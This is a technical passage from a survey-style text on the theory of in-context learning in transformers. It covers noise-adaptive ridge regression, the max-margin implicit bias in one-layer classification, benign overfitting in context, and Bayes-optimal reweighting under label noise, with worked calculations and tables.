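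Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough in a simplified case with two noise levels, σ₁ and σ₂. They give the inputs a variance of 1/N in each coordinate and let N go to infinity. XᵀX then approaches the identity, so the ridge solution is Xᵀy/(1 + σ²). Each label is almost pure noise, so ‖y‖²/N approaches σ².

1. The first layer takes a gradient step of size a, which gives the weight vector aXᵀy.
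2. The second layer rescales it by 1 + ω_yy‖y‖². If ω_yy = −c/N, this factor is 1 − cσ².
3. The result equals the ridge solution if a(1 − cσ²) = 1/(1 + σ²) at both noise levels.

For σ = 1 and σ = 3, the right-hand side is 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a = 0.55 and c = 1/11. The left-hand side is a straight line in σ² and the right-hand side is a curve, so these two layers can be exactly right at no more than two noise levels. At σ = 2, the model would multiply Xᵀy by 0.35 when the correct factor is 0.2. At σ = 5, it would multiply by −0.70 instead of 0.04 and get the sign of the prediction wrong.

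The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Real prompts are also harder because the labels contain signal as well as noise.

### What training finds

Each prompt had 20 examples in 10 dimensions. The noise level σ was drawn either uniformly between zero and a maximum, which was at most 7, or from a small set, {1, 3} or {1, 3, 5}. The query labels were noise-free, so any adaptation was a response to noise in the context labels. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained GD++, the diagonal model and a version with full weight matrices. The models had one to seven layers and trained for 200,000 steps of 2,048 prompts each, and the best of five runs was kept.

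They compared these models with three forms of ridge regression:

- Constant ridge uses one penalty for all prompts, tuned to the range of noise.
- Adaptive ridge first fits least squares, estimates σ² as the sum of squared residuals divided by N − d, and uses that estimate as the penalty.
- Tuned adaptive ridge also caps the estimate and multiplies it by a constant, with both numbers tuned to the range of noise.

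Adaptive ridge estimates σ² poorly on such short prompts. With N − d = 10, its estimate is typically off by about 45%. The cap helps because it rules out noise levels that never occur in training.

The table gives the average error beyond that of ridge regression with the true σ. (The paper's figures appear to be half the squared error. The formula derived earlier gives 3.55 for one layer on clean data, and the paper lists 1.77.)

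| | σ up to 3 | σ up to 5 | σ up to 7 | σ in {1, 3} | σ in {1, 3, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Diagonal, 2 layers | 0.188 | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| Diagonal, 4 layers | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Diagonal, 5 layers | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Full, 5 layers | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
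| Full, 7 layers | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Constant ridge | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Tuned adaptive ridge | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |

GD++ stops improving after three or four layers. Its final error matches that of constant ridge, as expected for a rule that is linear in the labels, except for σ up to 5, where it is slightly lower. No rule linear in the labels can beat ridge with the best single penalty, so imperfect tuning or sampling error probably explains the gap.

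The diagonal and full models keep improving. With four layers, they outperform adaptive ridge when the maximum σ is 4 or more, and on both discrete sets. With five layers, they do slightly worse than tuned adaptive ridge when the maximum is 2 or 3, roughly match it at 5, and beat it at 6 and 7. All three baselines have an advantage because they invert matrices exactly. Vladymyrov and colleagues report that adaptive ridge needs about 100 iterations to reach the same solution when it uses gradient descent instead.

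The paper describes two-layer models as behaving like GD++, with a single noise level in the middle of the range. This fits how the error varies with σ, but the average errors show that the description is incomplete. For σ up to 5, the two-layer diagonal model has an average error of 0.242, well below the 0.365 of constant ridge, so it must be making some use of the noise in the prompt. For σ up to 3, it does worse than constant ridge, probably because two layers are too few to solve even noise-free regression accurately. From three layers on, the error falls across the whole range of σ.

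Beating GD++ would be weaker evidence of adaptation to the noise level than beating constant ridge, because the diagonal model can beat GD++ even when there is no noise to estimate. On clean data, the two-layer diagonal model has an error of 0.265, compared with 0.341 for two-layer GD++. The extra flows evidently help a shallow model with the regression itself, but this advantage is gone by five layers.

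It is harder to say how close the deeper models come to the best possible rule, because Vladymyrov and colleagues don't compare them with it. That rule is a weighted average of ridge solutions, which is easy to compute when σ takes only two or three values. For σ in {1, 3}, the seven-layer full model has half the error of tuned adaptive ridge, so that baseline is clearly not the best possible rule.

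### Noise levels absent from training

Vladymyrov and colleagues also tested the models at noise levels that were not in the training set. When trained on σ = 1 and σ = 3, the full model had lower error than the diagonal model at those two levels but higher error at others. This may be because, as the two-layer calculation shows, weights that are exactly right at two noise levels can be badly wrong at others. The full model has more freedom to fit the training levels than the diagonal model, which has only four parameters per layer. When the training set was {1, 3, 5}, the full model's error also fluctuated more as σ varied.

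In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to output both a prediction and its own expected error. Each task's noise variance was drawn from an inverse-gamma distribution with a mean of about 1. On new tasks from the same distribution, both outputs were close to Bayes-optimal. They then changed the typical noise standard deviation, σ, to 0.5, 2 or 4. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which still assumed the training distribution, adjusted to the shift as examples accumulated. The transformer's estimates diverged from that predictor's, most of all after large shifts. Training on 65,536 tasks instead of 4,096 reduced the gap.

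Liu and colleagues conclude that near-optimal error on familiar tasks does not show that a transformer performs Bayesian inference. That seems right, but the test is severe. The variances in training had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only about 0.25, so learning to recognise a variance of 16 would have done little to reduce the training loss.

### Choosing a penalty by validation inside the prompt

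A statistician who doesn't know σ can try several penalties and keep the one that predicts held-out data best. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that does this in its forward pass:

1. It splits the context examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. Separate attention heads fit ridge regressions with K different penalties to the training part.
3. Three further layers compute each fit's error on the validation part and output one of the best fits, or an average of several that are nearly tied.

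For a mixture of K noise levels, they prove that the error of this transformer exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by at most a constant times (log K/N)^(1/3). This expression shrinks slowly as N grows and is still 0.33 for K = 2 and N = 20, so the guarantee is weak for prompts as short as those in the experiments above. Splitting the prompt also wastes data when examples are scarce, because the validation examples don't contribute to the fit. The Bayes-optimal average uses every example for both purposes.

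Besides showing that suitable weights exist, Bai and colleagues prove that any weights minimising the average loss on enough pre-training tasks will predict nearly optimally on new ones. This result applies to the exact minimiser within a class of transformers with bounded weights, which gradient descent might not reach. It also requires many tasks. One term of the bound scales as √(K³d²/(σ_min⁴B)), where B is the number of tasks, K is the number of noise levels and σ_min is the lowest of them. With K = 2, d = 20 and σ_min = 0.1, B has to exceed about 32 million before that term falls below 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

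Bai and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on a mix of tasks with noise levels σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, in 20 dimensions and with a signal variance of 1. At every prompt length up to 40, the model nearly matched the best ridge regression for each noise level. With 20 examples, it did better across the two levels than ridge regression with any single penalty. Models trained at only one level did well there and worse at the other. These results are good evidence that the model adapts to the noise, but they don't show that it does so by splitting the prompt into training and validation examples. Weighting ridge solutions by their probability or rescaling labels could produce much the same predictions. Bai and colleagues leave open how their trained models work internally.

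More is known about the mechanism in the linear models of Vladymyrov and colleagues. When these models are trained without ω_xy and ω_yy, their error returns to that of constant ridge, so the adaptation needs at least one of these flows. Because the comparison removes both at once, it doesn't show which matters more. The analysis also treats each flow mostly in isolation, while a trained layer uses all four together.

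Constructions like these show that a given depth is sufficient, but transformers may need far fewer layers. In the pre-training theorem of Bai and colleagues, the number of layers grows roughly as 1/σ_min², because gradient descent converges slowly when the noise is low and the penalty is therefore small. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give a construction that computes both the predictive mean and the predictive variance, and it also converges faster when σ² is larger. Their construction has a known σ² written into its weights, and they leave a full treatment of unknown noise levels to future work. Yet the seven-layer GD++ models, which also reshape the inputs, solved noise-free regression with an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹².

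### Does this count as a new procedure?

By the first section's criterion, varying the noise level from task to task changes the algorithm and not just a constant in it, because no fixed ridge penalty describes these models. With σ up to 5, the seven-layer models have about an eighth of the error of the best single penalty, and with σ in {1, 3} the full model has less than a twentieth. Ridge regression with an estimated penalty could still be called ridge regression, but its penalty depends on the labels in the prompt, so no constant can replace it.

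Transformers learn to estimate the noise level σ because it varies from task to task. If σ is the same in every task, the Bayes-optimal rule is linear in the labels, and a deep model gains nothing by estimating σ. Lutz and colleagues found the same classification rule with and without 30% label noise, but the corruption rate was fixed in each case, so their model would have gained nothing by estimating it. Their result therefore does not show what a model learns when the rate varies.

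Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of a linear transformer, with full or diagonal weights, only transforms the original inputs and labels linearly, with coefficients computed from the prompt. Their recursion implies that the prediction can depend on the context only through XᵀX, Xᵀy and ‖y‖². When the noise is Gaussian, these three quantities contain all the information in the prompt about w and σ.

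Heavy-tailed noise, by contrast, makes a few labels wildly wrong. Student's t-distribution, a common model of such noise, is equivalent to Gaussian noise with a different variance for each example, so a good rule would find the unreliable examples and give them less weight. A linear transformer of any depth can't do this, because it makes the same prediction for any two prompts with the same three quantities, even if only one contains an obvious outlier. Softmax attention doesn't have this restriction, but the experiments above don't test whether a transformer that uses it would learn to give unreliable examples less weight.

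Recent papers study related unknowns. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes the distribution of the tasks' weight vectors heavy-tailed but doesn't change the noise. In its regression experiments with 64 context examples, light-tailed pre-training gave the lowest error under small shifts in the task distribution, and heavy-tailed pre-training did better under large ones. That advantage disappeared when there were few pre-training tasks. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), the model isn't told whether a task uses all the input dimensions or only half of them. The Bayes-optimal rule is again a weighted average, here of two least-squares solutions. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that pre-trained transformers can adapt optimally to functions of unknown smoothness, even under some shifts between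 training and test tasks. Transformers can therefore adapt to unknown properties of a task other than its noise level, but none of these papers establishes what a model learns when the noise itself has heavy tails.

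## What is learned from clean classification tasks with a strong signal?

The one-layer model cannot estimate the noise in a prompt, so pre-training can only determine its matrix W. Frei and Vardi (ICLR 2025) work out which W gradient descent finds when every pre-training label is correct and the classes are far apart. Their result is the baseline for judging the effect of noise or a weak signal.

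### The tasks and the assumptions

As before, each of the B pre-training tasks has a class centre μ in a random direction at distance R from the origin, and inputs x = yμ + z. Frei and Vardi allow the Gaussian spread z to have any covariance, but here we can assume unit variance in every direction. The training loss for one task is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the query label times the prediction ŷ, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over one fixed set of B tasks.

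Test prompts can be harder than the training prompts. They have M examples, their signal strength R̃ may be smaller than R, and each label is wrong with probability p < 1/2.

Frei and Vardi make three assumptions, in which C is a large constant and δ is a small probability of drawing an unlucky training set:

- **R is at least C√d.** The signal then outweighs the spread within each task and in comparisons between tasks.
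- **B is at least c_B·d.** The ratio c_B may shrink as d grows, but the guarantee weakens with it.
- **d is at least C log⁴(2B²/δ).** This technical condition keeps many random sums close to their means at the same time.

The first assumption is very strong. In the paper's experiments R = 5√d, so at d = 1,000 each centre lies 158 standard deviations from the class boundary. A single context example is then almost as good as knowing μ, because the distance between y₁x₁ and μ is only about 32. This is why the theorems allow N = 1.

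A much weaker signal would be enough to fit the training tasks. If W is the identity, the margin on a task is R² plus noise terms of about R and √(d/N), so R only has to be well above 1 and (d/N)^(1/4), with some allowance for the number of tasks. The proof needs R ≥ C√d to compare different tasks. The inner product of two queries from different tasks has a term of about R²/√d from their centres and a term of about √d from their spreads, and the second term dominates unless R² is at least d.

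### From gradient descent to the max-margin solution

Write g for a task's average of yᵢxᵢ. The margin on that task is then the sum of the entries of W, each multiplied by the matching entry of the matrix

A = (query label) · g xᵀ.

Pre-training is therefore ordinary linear classification, with B data points (the matrices A) and d² weights (the entries of W). With d = B = 1,000, there are a million weights and only a thousand conditions to satisfy, so infinitely many directions of W fit every task. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that in such cases only some of these directions generalise well. How well the trained model generalises depends on which direction the training method finds.

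Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for linear models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If some W classifies every training case correctly, scaling it up always lowers the logistic loss. The loss has no minimum at any finite W, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can settle.
2. Once the margins are large, a case pulls on W with a force proportional to exp(−m). A case with margin 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with margin 20, so the cases with the smallest margins take over.
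3. The direction of W therefore becomes a combination of those cases, with no negative weights. This property identifies the max-margin solution, which has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) among all W with every margin at least 1.

For the transformer, this means that W ends up pointing in the direction of

W = Σ λ_τ A_τ,

where τ runs over the pre-training tasks. Each λ_τ is zero or positive, and it is zero for any task whose margin exceeds 1. Nothing in the loss penalises large weights, so the preference for this solution is a case of implicit regularisation. It belongs to gradient descent in particular: Soudry and colleagues note that an adaptive method such as Adam changes it.

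Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the distance from that direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 300 to 90,000.

### How close is W to a multiple of the identity?

With a strong signal, each A_τ is close to μμᵀ, where μ is that task's centre. The average of μμᵀ over all directions of μ is (R²/d) times the identity. W should therefore be roughly a multiple of the identity if there are many tasks and their weights λ_τ are roughly equal.

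Frei and Vardi can't assume equal weights, so they bound two summary numbers instead. One is the trace of W, the sum of its diagonal entries. For a new task whose centre has length R̃, the useful part of the prediction is μᵀWμ, and its average is R̃² tr(W)/d. The other is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖, which limits how far the prediction fluctuates around that average. The bounds follow in three steps:

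1. The matrix 2I/R² gives every training task a margin of at least 1. The max-margin W has the smallest norm of all such matrices, so ‖W‖ is at most 2√d/R². (A wrong query label would break this step, because it makes that task's margin negative.)
2. Each A_τ has a trace of at least R²/2, so tr(W) is at least R²/2 times the sum of the λ_τ. The trace of a d × d matrix is also at most √d times its norm. Together these facts limit the sum of the λ_τ to 4d/R⁴.
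3. The margin of each task has to reach 1. The task's own term adds about λ_τR⁴, and every other task adds about R⁴/d times its own weight, because the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. When B is at least d, the margins can only reach 1 if the λ_τ add up to about d/R⁴ or more, up to logarithmic factors.

The result is a trace of about d/R² and a norm of about √d/R², which are exactly the values for I/R².

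Agreement up to constants and logarithms doesn't force W itself to be close to I/R², however. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, use the same two numbers to measure the distance. The squared distance from W to the nearest multiple of the identity is

‖W‖² − tr(W)²/d.

A rough calculation shows how large this is. Suppose the spread is negligible, all the λ_τ are equal and B is well below d². Setting every margin to 1 gives λ = 1/(R⁴(1 + B/d)), and then

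tr(W) = s/R² and ‖W‖² = s/R⁴, with s = Bd/(B + d).

The share of ‖W‖² that lies outside the identity part is d/(B + d), where B is the number of tasks and d is the number of dimensions. This share is 10% when B = 9d, 50% when B = d, and 97% when d = 1,000 and B = 32.

Even a large remainder does little harm, because it pushes the prediction up for some new centres and down for others, while the identity part always pushes it toward the correct answer. For d = B = 1,000, the average of μᵀWμ is about 22 times its typical fluctuation. The trained model therefore behaves much like one that compares the query with the average of yᵢxᵢ, although half of the squared norm of its matrix reflects the particular training tasks.

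With unlimited tasks, the remainder disappears. Rysmakhanov and colleagues prove this for a related problem in which each label is random, with a probability that depends on the input, and the loss includes a small penalty on large weights. Rotating every task by the same rotation leaves the expected loss unchanged, and the loss has only one minimum, so the best W must also be unchanged by every rotation, which is true only of multiples of the identity. The argument also applies to Frei and Vardi's tasks if one adds the same penalty, since those tasks have no preferred direction either. With limited tasks, the remainder adds noise to the prediction, and a longer test prompt does not average that noise away.

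### The guarantee for new tasks

Frei and Vardi's generalisation theorem covers the max-margin W. With probability at least 1 − 10δ over the pre-training data, the chance of misclassifying the query of a new task is at most

p + 2exp(−cM) + 2exp(−cρ√d) + 4exp(−cρR̃) + 2exp(−cρ√M·R̃²/√d).

Here c is a positive constant and ρ = min(c_B, 1)/log²(2B²/δ). If the test labels are clean, the first two terms drop out.

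Each term corresponds to one source of error. If a fraction q of the context labels is wrong, the context average is (1 − 2q)μ + z/√M, and the query times its true label is μ + z′, where z and z′ are independent Gaussian vectors. The prediction multiplies these two vectors through W.

- The term p covers a query whose own label is wrong, so that a correct prediction counts as an error.
- The term with M alone covers prompts in which close to half of the labels, or more, are wrong.
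- The term with √d covers new centres in directions that W handles badly.
- The term with R̃ alone covers unlucky overlaps between the centre and either spread.
- The last term covers overlap between the two spreads. A longer prompt reduces it.

When B is at least d, training on clean, easy tasks produces a rule that also works on noisy and much harder ones. The test signal R̃ can be far below the √d required in training. It only has to exceed logarithmic factors, provided that M is large compared with d/R̃⁴, again up to logarithms. Label flips in the prompt mainly increase the number of examples needed.

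Frei and Vardi also note that about √d pre-training tasks can be enough. In that case ρ is about 1/√d, and the term with R̃ alone is small only if R̃ is well above √d. So the theorem covers a weak test signal only when there are more training tasks.

The logarithms also make the theorem uninformative at realistic sizes. With B = d and δ = 0.001, ρ√d exceeds 1 only when d is close to two million, even if every constant equals 1. For a model with a thousand dimensions, the evidence has to come from experiments and from approximate calculations like the one above.

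### Does the training signal have to be so strong?

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) removes most of the first assumption. It studies the same model and the same kind of tasks, still with clean labels, but lets R fall from about √d to a multiple of √log(B/δ). At that level, all B query inputs are likely to lie on the correct side of their tasks' true boundaries.

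With the weaker signal, each pre-training task needs a number of context examples proportional to d/R², where one was enough before. For the full guarantee, the number of tasks must also grow as d²/R² if the centres can point in any direction. At d = 1,000 and R = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 10 examples per task and 10,000 tasks.

The estimates for W keep the same form, with a trace of at least about d/R² and a norm of at most about √d/R². Weakening the signal from R ≈ √d to R ≈ √log B increases the amount of data needed but, judging by the trace and norm alone, does not change the kind of W that training finds. The theorem doesn't cover signals as weak as R = 1.

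One run by Chandrupatla and colleagues is consistent with this, although they flipped a fifth of its context and query labels. It used 1,000 dimensions and R near 9, compared with √d ≈ 32. They call the result benign overfitting, meaning high accuracy both on the noisy labels in the prompt and on new queries. They drew a new batch of tasks at every step, so the model trained on up to a thousand times as many tasks as a single batch holds.

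Magen and Vardi also need fewer tasks. If the signal is about √d in both training and testing, the number of tasks only has to grow as a power of log d, whereas Frei and Vardi's theorem requires about √d tasks. The rough calculation above suggests why. The result depends on the ratio of tr(W) to ‖W‖, which is about √B when there are few tasks, but Frei and Vardi's bounds only guarantee about B/√d.

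In Magen and Vardi's main case, all class centres lie in a shared k-dimensional subspace. W then resembles the projection onto that subspace, divided by R², so the model ignores directions that never carry signal and averages the context examples in the rest. For a new task, it needs about k/R̃⁴ context examples, up to logarithmic factors, while any method that sees only the prompt needs about d/R̃⁴. In their test with d = 500, k = 30 and 20,000 training tasks, the trained model performed nearly as well as averaging with the true subspace known in advance, and better than both plain averaging and a support vector machine fitted to the prompt. They leave open whether W becomes exactly this projection with unlimited tasks.

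### Benign overfitting in context

When a prompt contains some wrong labels and the query is one of the prompt's own inputs, a model can repeat the label it was given, even if it is wrong, or predict a different one. Frei and Vardi call it benign overfitting in context when a model repeats every label in the prompt, including the wrong ones, but still classifies new queries with an error close to p, the lowest possible when the query labels are noisy too. Their hypothetical example is a prompt of countries and capitals that lists Glasgow as the capital of the UK. The model would answer "Glasgow" for the UK but still answer "Ottawa" for Canada, which was not in the prompt.

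The weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in ordinary benign overfitting, where a model fits wrong labels during training.

The effect is easiest to see when W is the identity. If f of the M labels in a prompt are wrong, the sum of all yᵢxᵢ is (M − 2f)μ plus the spreads of the examples.

- **A new query.** Multiplying the sum by a new input and its true label gives about (M − 2f)R̃². This is positive whenever most labels are right.
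- **A prompt example with a wrong label.** Its input times its given label is −μ plus its spread. The centres now contribute −(M − 2f)R̃², which favours the true label. But the example's own spread is also in the sum, and its product with itself is about d. The total is d − (M − 2f)R̃², and the model repeats the wrong label if this is positive.

In high dimensions, an example's inner product with itself can outweigh everything else in the prompt. At d = 10,000, the inner product of a spread with itself is about 10,000, while that of two different spreads is about 100, so the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Each example therefore largely determines the model's answer at its own input and has little influence at any other single point. But the examples' small contributions along μ add up, and their sum determines the answer for new queries.

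The table shows the scores for d = 10,000 and M = 10 with two wrong labels. A positive score in the second column means that the model repeats the wrong label, and a positive score in the third means that it classifies the query correctly.

| R̃ | Prompt example with a wrong label | New query | Typical noise in the new-query score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,850 | 150 | 320 |
| 31.6 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 380 |
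| 100 | −50,000 | 60,000 | 750 |

At R̃ = 5 the model repeats the wrong labels and misclassifies about a third of new queries, so the overfitting is harmful. At R̃ = 31.6 it still repeats the wrong labels but classifies new queries well, so the overfitting is benign. At R̃ = 100 the signal is so strong that the model predicts the correct labels instead of repeating the wrong ones, so it doesn't overfit.

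Frei and Vardi's second theorem extends this to the actual max-margin W, under the same assumptions as before. The probability that the model fails to repeat at least one of the M labels is at most

4M exp(−cρ√d/√M) + 8M exp(−cρd/(M·max(R̃², R̃))).

The proof follows the same reasoning, but the match of a spread with itself becomes zᵀWz, which is close to tr(W), and the overlap of two different spreads is of order ‖W‖. Since tr(W) is larger by a factor of about √d, up to logarithms, the self-match is still larger than the overlap.

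In the worked case, B = d, M is a large constant and R̃ = d^β, with β between 1/4 and 1/2. As d grows, the probability that the model repeats every label in the prompt approaches 1, because β < 1/2 makes R̃² much smaller than d. The error on new queries approaches a limit of at most p + 0.0001, where the 0.0001 comes from prompts with too many wrong labels. This bound requires β > 1/4, which makes R̃² much larger than √d, the size of the overlap between the context spread and the query spread.

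The lower limit on β holds for any learner. Magen and Vardi cite a bound by Giraud and Verzelen showing that any method that uses only the M examples has an error of at least c·exp(−c′·min(R̃², MR̃⁴/d)) for some constants c and c′. So with a fixed number of examples, no method can reach a small error unless R̃ is at least about d^(1/4). The upper limit is specific to the averaging rule, and exceeding it does not reduce accuracy on new queries.

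### What the finite-step experiments test

Frei and Vardi's theorems both concern the limit of infinite training, so they also ran gradient descent for 300 steps, starting from W = 0 with a step size of 0.01. The training tasks had R = 5√d and N = 40, and they averaged each accuracy over 2,500 test tasks. Raising R̃ produced the same three regimes as in the table. Accuracy on new queries improved as the number of pre-training tasks approached d, and fewer tasks were enough when R̃ was large.

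Although the direction of W converges slowly, 300 steps are enough, and a calculation from the paper's stated settings suggests that even one is. At W = 0 every task has equal weight in the gradient, so the first step sets W to 0.005 times the average of the matrices A_τ. The margin on a training task is then about 0.005·R⁴(1/B + 1/d), which is 6,250 for d = B = 1,000. A task with that margin has a weight proportional to exp(−6250), which standard floating-point formats round to zero, so the other 299 steps should leave W unchanged. The step size is also more than a thousand times too large for the convergence theorem of Soudry and colleagues to apply.

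The experiments therefore appear to test a W in which every task has equal weight, rather than the slow approach to the max-margin solution. In this strong-signal setting the max-margin weights should be nearly equal too, so the two matrices point in almost the same direction. With a weaker signal or a much smaller step size, the margins would grow more slowly, and some tasks could gain more weight than others during training.

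## What would the best algorithm be for noisy or weak-signal classification?

When pre-trained on clean tasks with a strong signal, the one-layer model learns a rule close to plain averaging, which classifies x by the sign of (average of yᵢxᵢ) · x. Whether noise or a weak signal should change that rule depends on the Bayes-optimal rule for the same tasks. Pre-training on fresh tasks pushes a large enough model toward the Bayes-optimal rule. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives some experimental support from regression. In its experiments on three families of functions, with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, the transformer's error quickly approached that of the Bayes-optimal rule at every level.

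The derivation below is original to this text, except where it credits a source. It assumes Gaussian spread with unit variance in every direction.

### A weak signal leaves the rule unchanged

When labels are clean, an input x with label y has a density proportional to exp(−‖x − yμ‖²/2), given the centre μ. The length of μ is fixed at R, so the only factor that varies with the direction of μ is exp(yx·μ). If S is the sum of all yᵢxᵢ in the prompt, each possible centre has a probability proportional to exp(S·μ).

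A query x with label +1 would add x to this sum, and one with label −1 would subtract it. The odds between the two labels are therefore the average of exp((S + x)·μ) over the sphere, divided by the average of exp((S − x)·μ). By symmetry, each average depends only on the length of the vector in brackets, and it grows with that length. So +1 is the more likely label exactly when S + x is longer than S − x, which happens when

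S · x > 0.

The best algorithm is plain averaging, which is exactly optimal for every R, d and N, even if R varies from task to task. In regression, by contrast, a model does better by estimating the noise level when it varies.

R does affect confidence. When NR² is well below d, the log-odds are about 2R²(S·x)/d, so a weaker signal requires a smaller W with the same shape. Rescaling W does not change any predicted class.

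The error does rise as the signal weakens. The table gives the approximate error on clean queries for d = 100.

| R | Centre known exactly | 200 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 39% | 46% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 34% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) prove in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* that the best single layer of linear attention predicts with this sign, and give an exact formula for its error. They also trained such layers with d = 10 and R = 1, a weak signal by the standards of the previous section, and the layers matched the accuracy of plain averaging. One layer of softmax attention did worse, even with 50 correctly labelled examples.

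This result depends on equal variances. Suppose instead that the spread has a known variance v that can differ between directions, and that the centres are Gaussian with mean squared length R². The best W then has an entry for each direction proportional to 1/(v(vd/R² + N + 1)). With d = 100 and N = 20, the entry for variance 1 is 4.5 times the entry for variance 4 at R = 10, and 14 times at R = 1, because relying on the noisier directions is riskier when the signal is weak. The rule is still (average of yᵢxᵢ) · W x, so one layer can represent it.

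### Flipped labels call for weights

Now suppose that each context label is wrong with probability p. Multiplying an input by its given label produces a point centred at μ if the label is right and at −μ if it is wrong. Write t = yᵢxᵢ·μ for how well an example agrees with a candidate centre. The example then adds

log[(1 − p)eᵗ + pe⁻ᵗ]

to the log-likelihood of that centre. The slope of this expression with respect to t is the weight the example deserves. It works out as tanh(t + ½ log((1 − p)/p)), which equals the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong.

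| Agreement t | Weight at p = 0 | Weight at p = 0.2 | Weight at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.66 |
| −3 | 1 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

With clean labels, the best rule gives every example a weight of 1, which is averaging. When some labels are flipped, the best rule largely ignores examples whose labels are in doubt and reverses labels that strongly contradict the candidate centre. At p = 0.2, the weight changes sign at t = −0.69.

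A model has to estimate μ and the weights together, since each depends on the other. Weinberger and Bresler (2021), in *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures*, analyse the standard method for doing this, expectation–maximisation (EM). In the notation used here, it works as follows:

1. Start with the estimate μ = 0. Every t is then zero, so every example gets the same weight, 1 − 2p.
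2. Take the weighted average of the yᵢxᵢ as the new estimate of μ.
3. Recompute each weight from the new estimate, and repeat.

The first pass is plain averaging, up to a constant. Averaging therefore stands in the same relation to the best rule for noisy classification as a single gradient step does to ridge regression. (EM looks for the single most likely centre, while the Bayes-optimal rule averages over all plausible ones. The two nearly agree when the prompt determines μ well.)

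Reweighting can't correct for a prompt in which most labels are wrong. An algorithm can find the line through μ and −μ from the inputs alone, but it needs the labels to determine which end belongs to class +1.

### When does reweighting help?

If every t is small, the log-likelihood of an example is close to (1 − 2p)t plus a constant. Summing over the prompt gives (1 − 2p)S·μ, which is the clean-case expression with S scaled by 1 − 2p, so averaging is again the best rule. When the signal is weak, no single example contradicts the rest strongly enough to justify reversing its label.

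"Weak" here means weak relative to 1 − 2p. For bounded R and prompts with more than about d examples, Weinberger and Bresler prove that the error in estimating μ shrinks as √(d/N) / (1 − 2p) for averaging and √(d/N) / max(1 − 2p, R) for EM, up to constants and logarithms. EM therefore has a better rate than averaging once R exceeds about 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 at p = 0.2 and 0.2 at p = 0.4.

The constants come from a calculation of statistical efficiency. For prompts that are long compared with d, the table shows how many examples averaging needs for each one that ideal reweighting needs.

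| R | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 23 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 25 |

The ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 2.8 and 25 in the two columns. At that limit, the best rule identifies practically every wrong label and uses those examples as if they had been labeled correctly.

A rule that needs fewer examples doesn't always predict noticeably better. It does when R = 2 and p = 0.4, with 200 examples in 20 dimensions. Averaging then gets about 8% of clean queries wrong, while ideal reweighting gets under 3% wrong, close to the 2.3% that remains when μ is known. But at a much larger R, the two classes form separate clusters and both rules amount to a majority vote on which cluster is which, so they give the same answers. The two procedures differ most when the signal is strong, but their accuracy differs mainly at intermediate signals with many wrong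 labels.

They also differ on the prompt's own inputs. In the earlier example with d = 10,000, ten examples and R̃ = 31.6, averaging repeated the two wrong labels. For each mislabeled input, the other nine examples contribute −7,000 to the score, which is strong evidence that the label is wrong. A rule that estimated the hidden true class would reverse it. Pre-training doesn't directly reward this correction, because its queries are always new inputs.

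So label noise calls for a different procedure mainly when the signal is strong relative to 1 − 2p. Flipped query labels are not a further reason to change the procedure. When tasks are fresh, the best prediction stays the same as long as a query label is wrong with probability below one half, because the most likely true class is then also the most likely observed label.

### One linear layer cannot reweight

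The one-layer model receives the context only as an average, and an average doesn't show which examples disagree with the rest. One dimension is enough to see the problem. Let μ be either +2 or −2, let p = 0.2, and consider two prompts of four examples:

- In the first prompt, the values of yᵢxᵢ are −4, 1, 1 and 1.
- In the second, they are −2, −1, −1 and 3.

Both prompts add up to −1, so the one-layer model treats them identically whatever its W. But the likelihood favours μ = +2 by about 13 to 1 in the first prompt, and μ = −2 by 14 to 1 in the second. Under the formula above, no single example, not even the −4, can shift the odds by more than a factor of four, which is the odds that a label is right.

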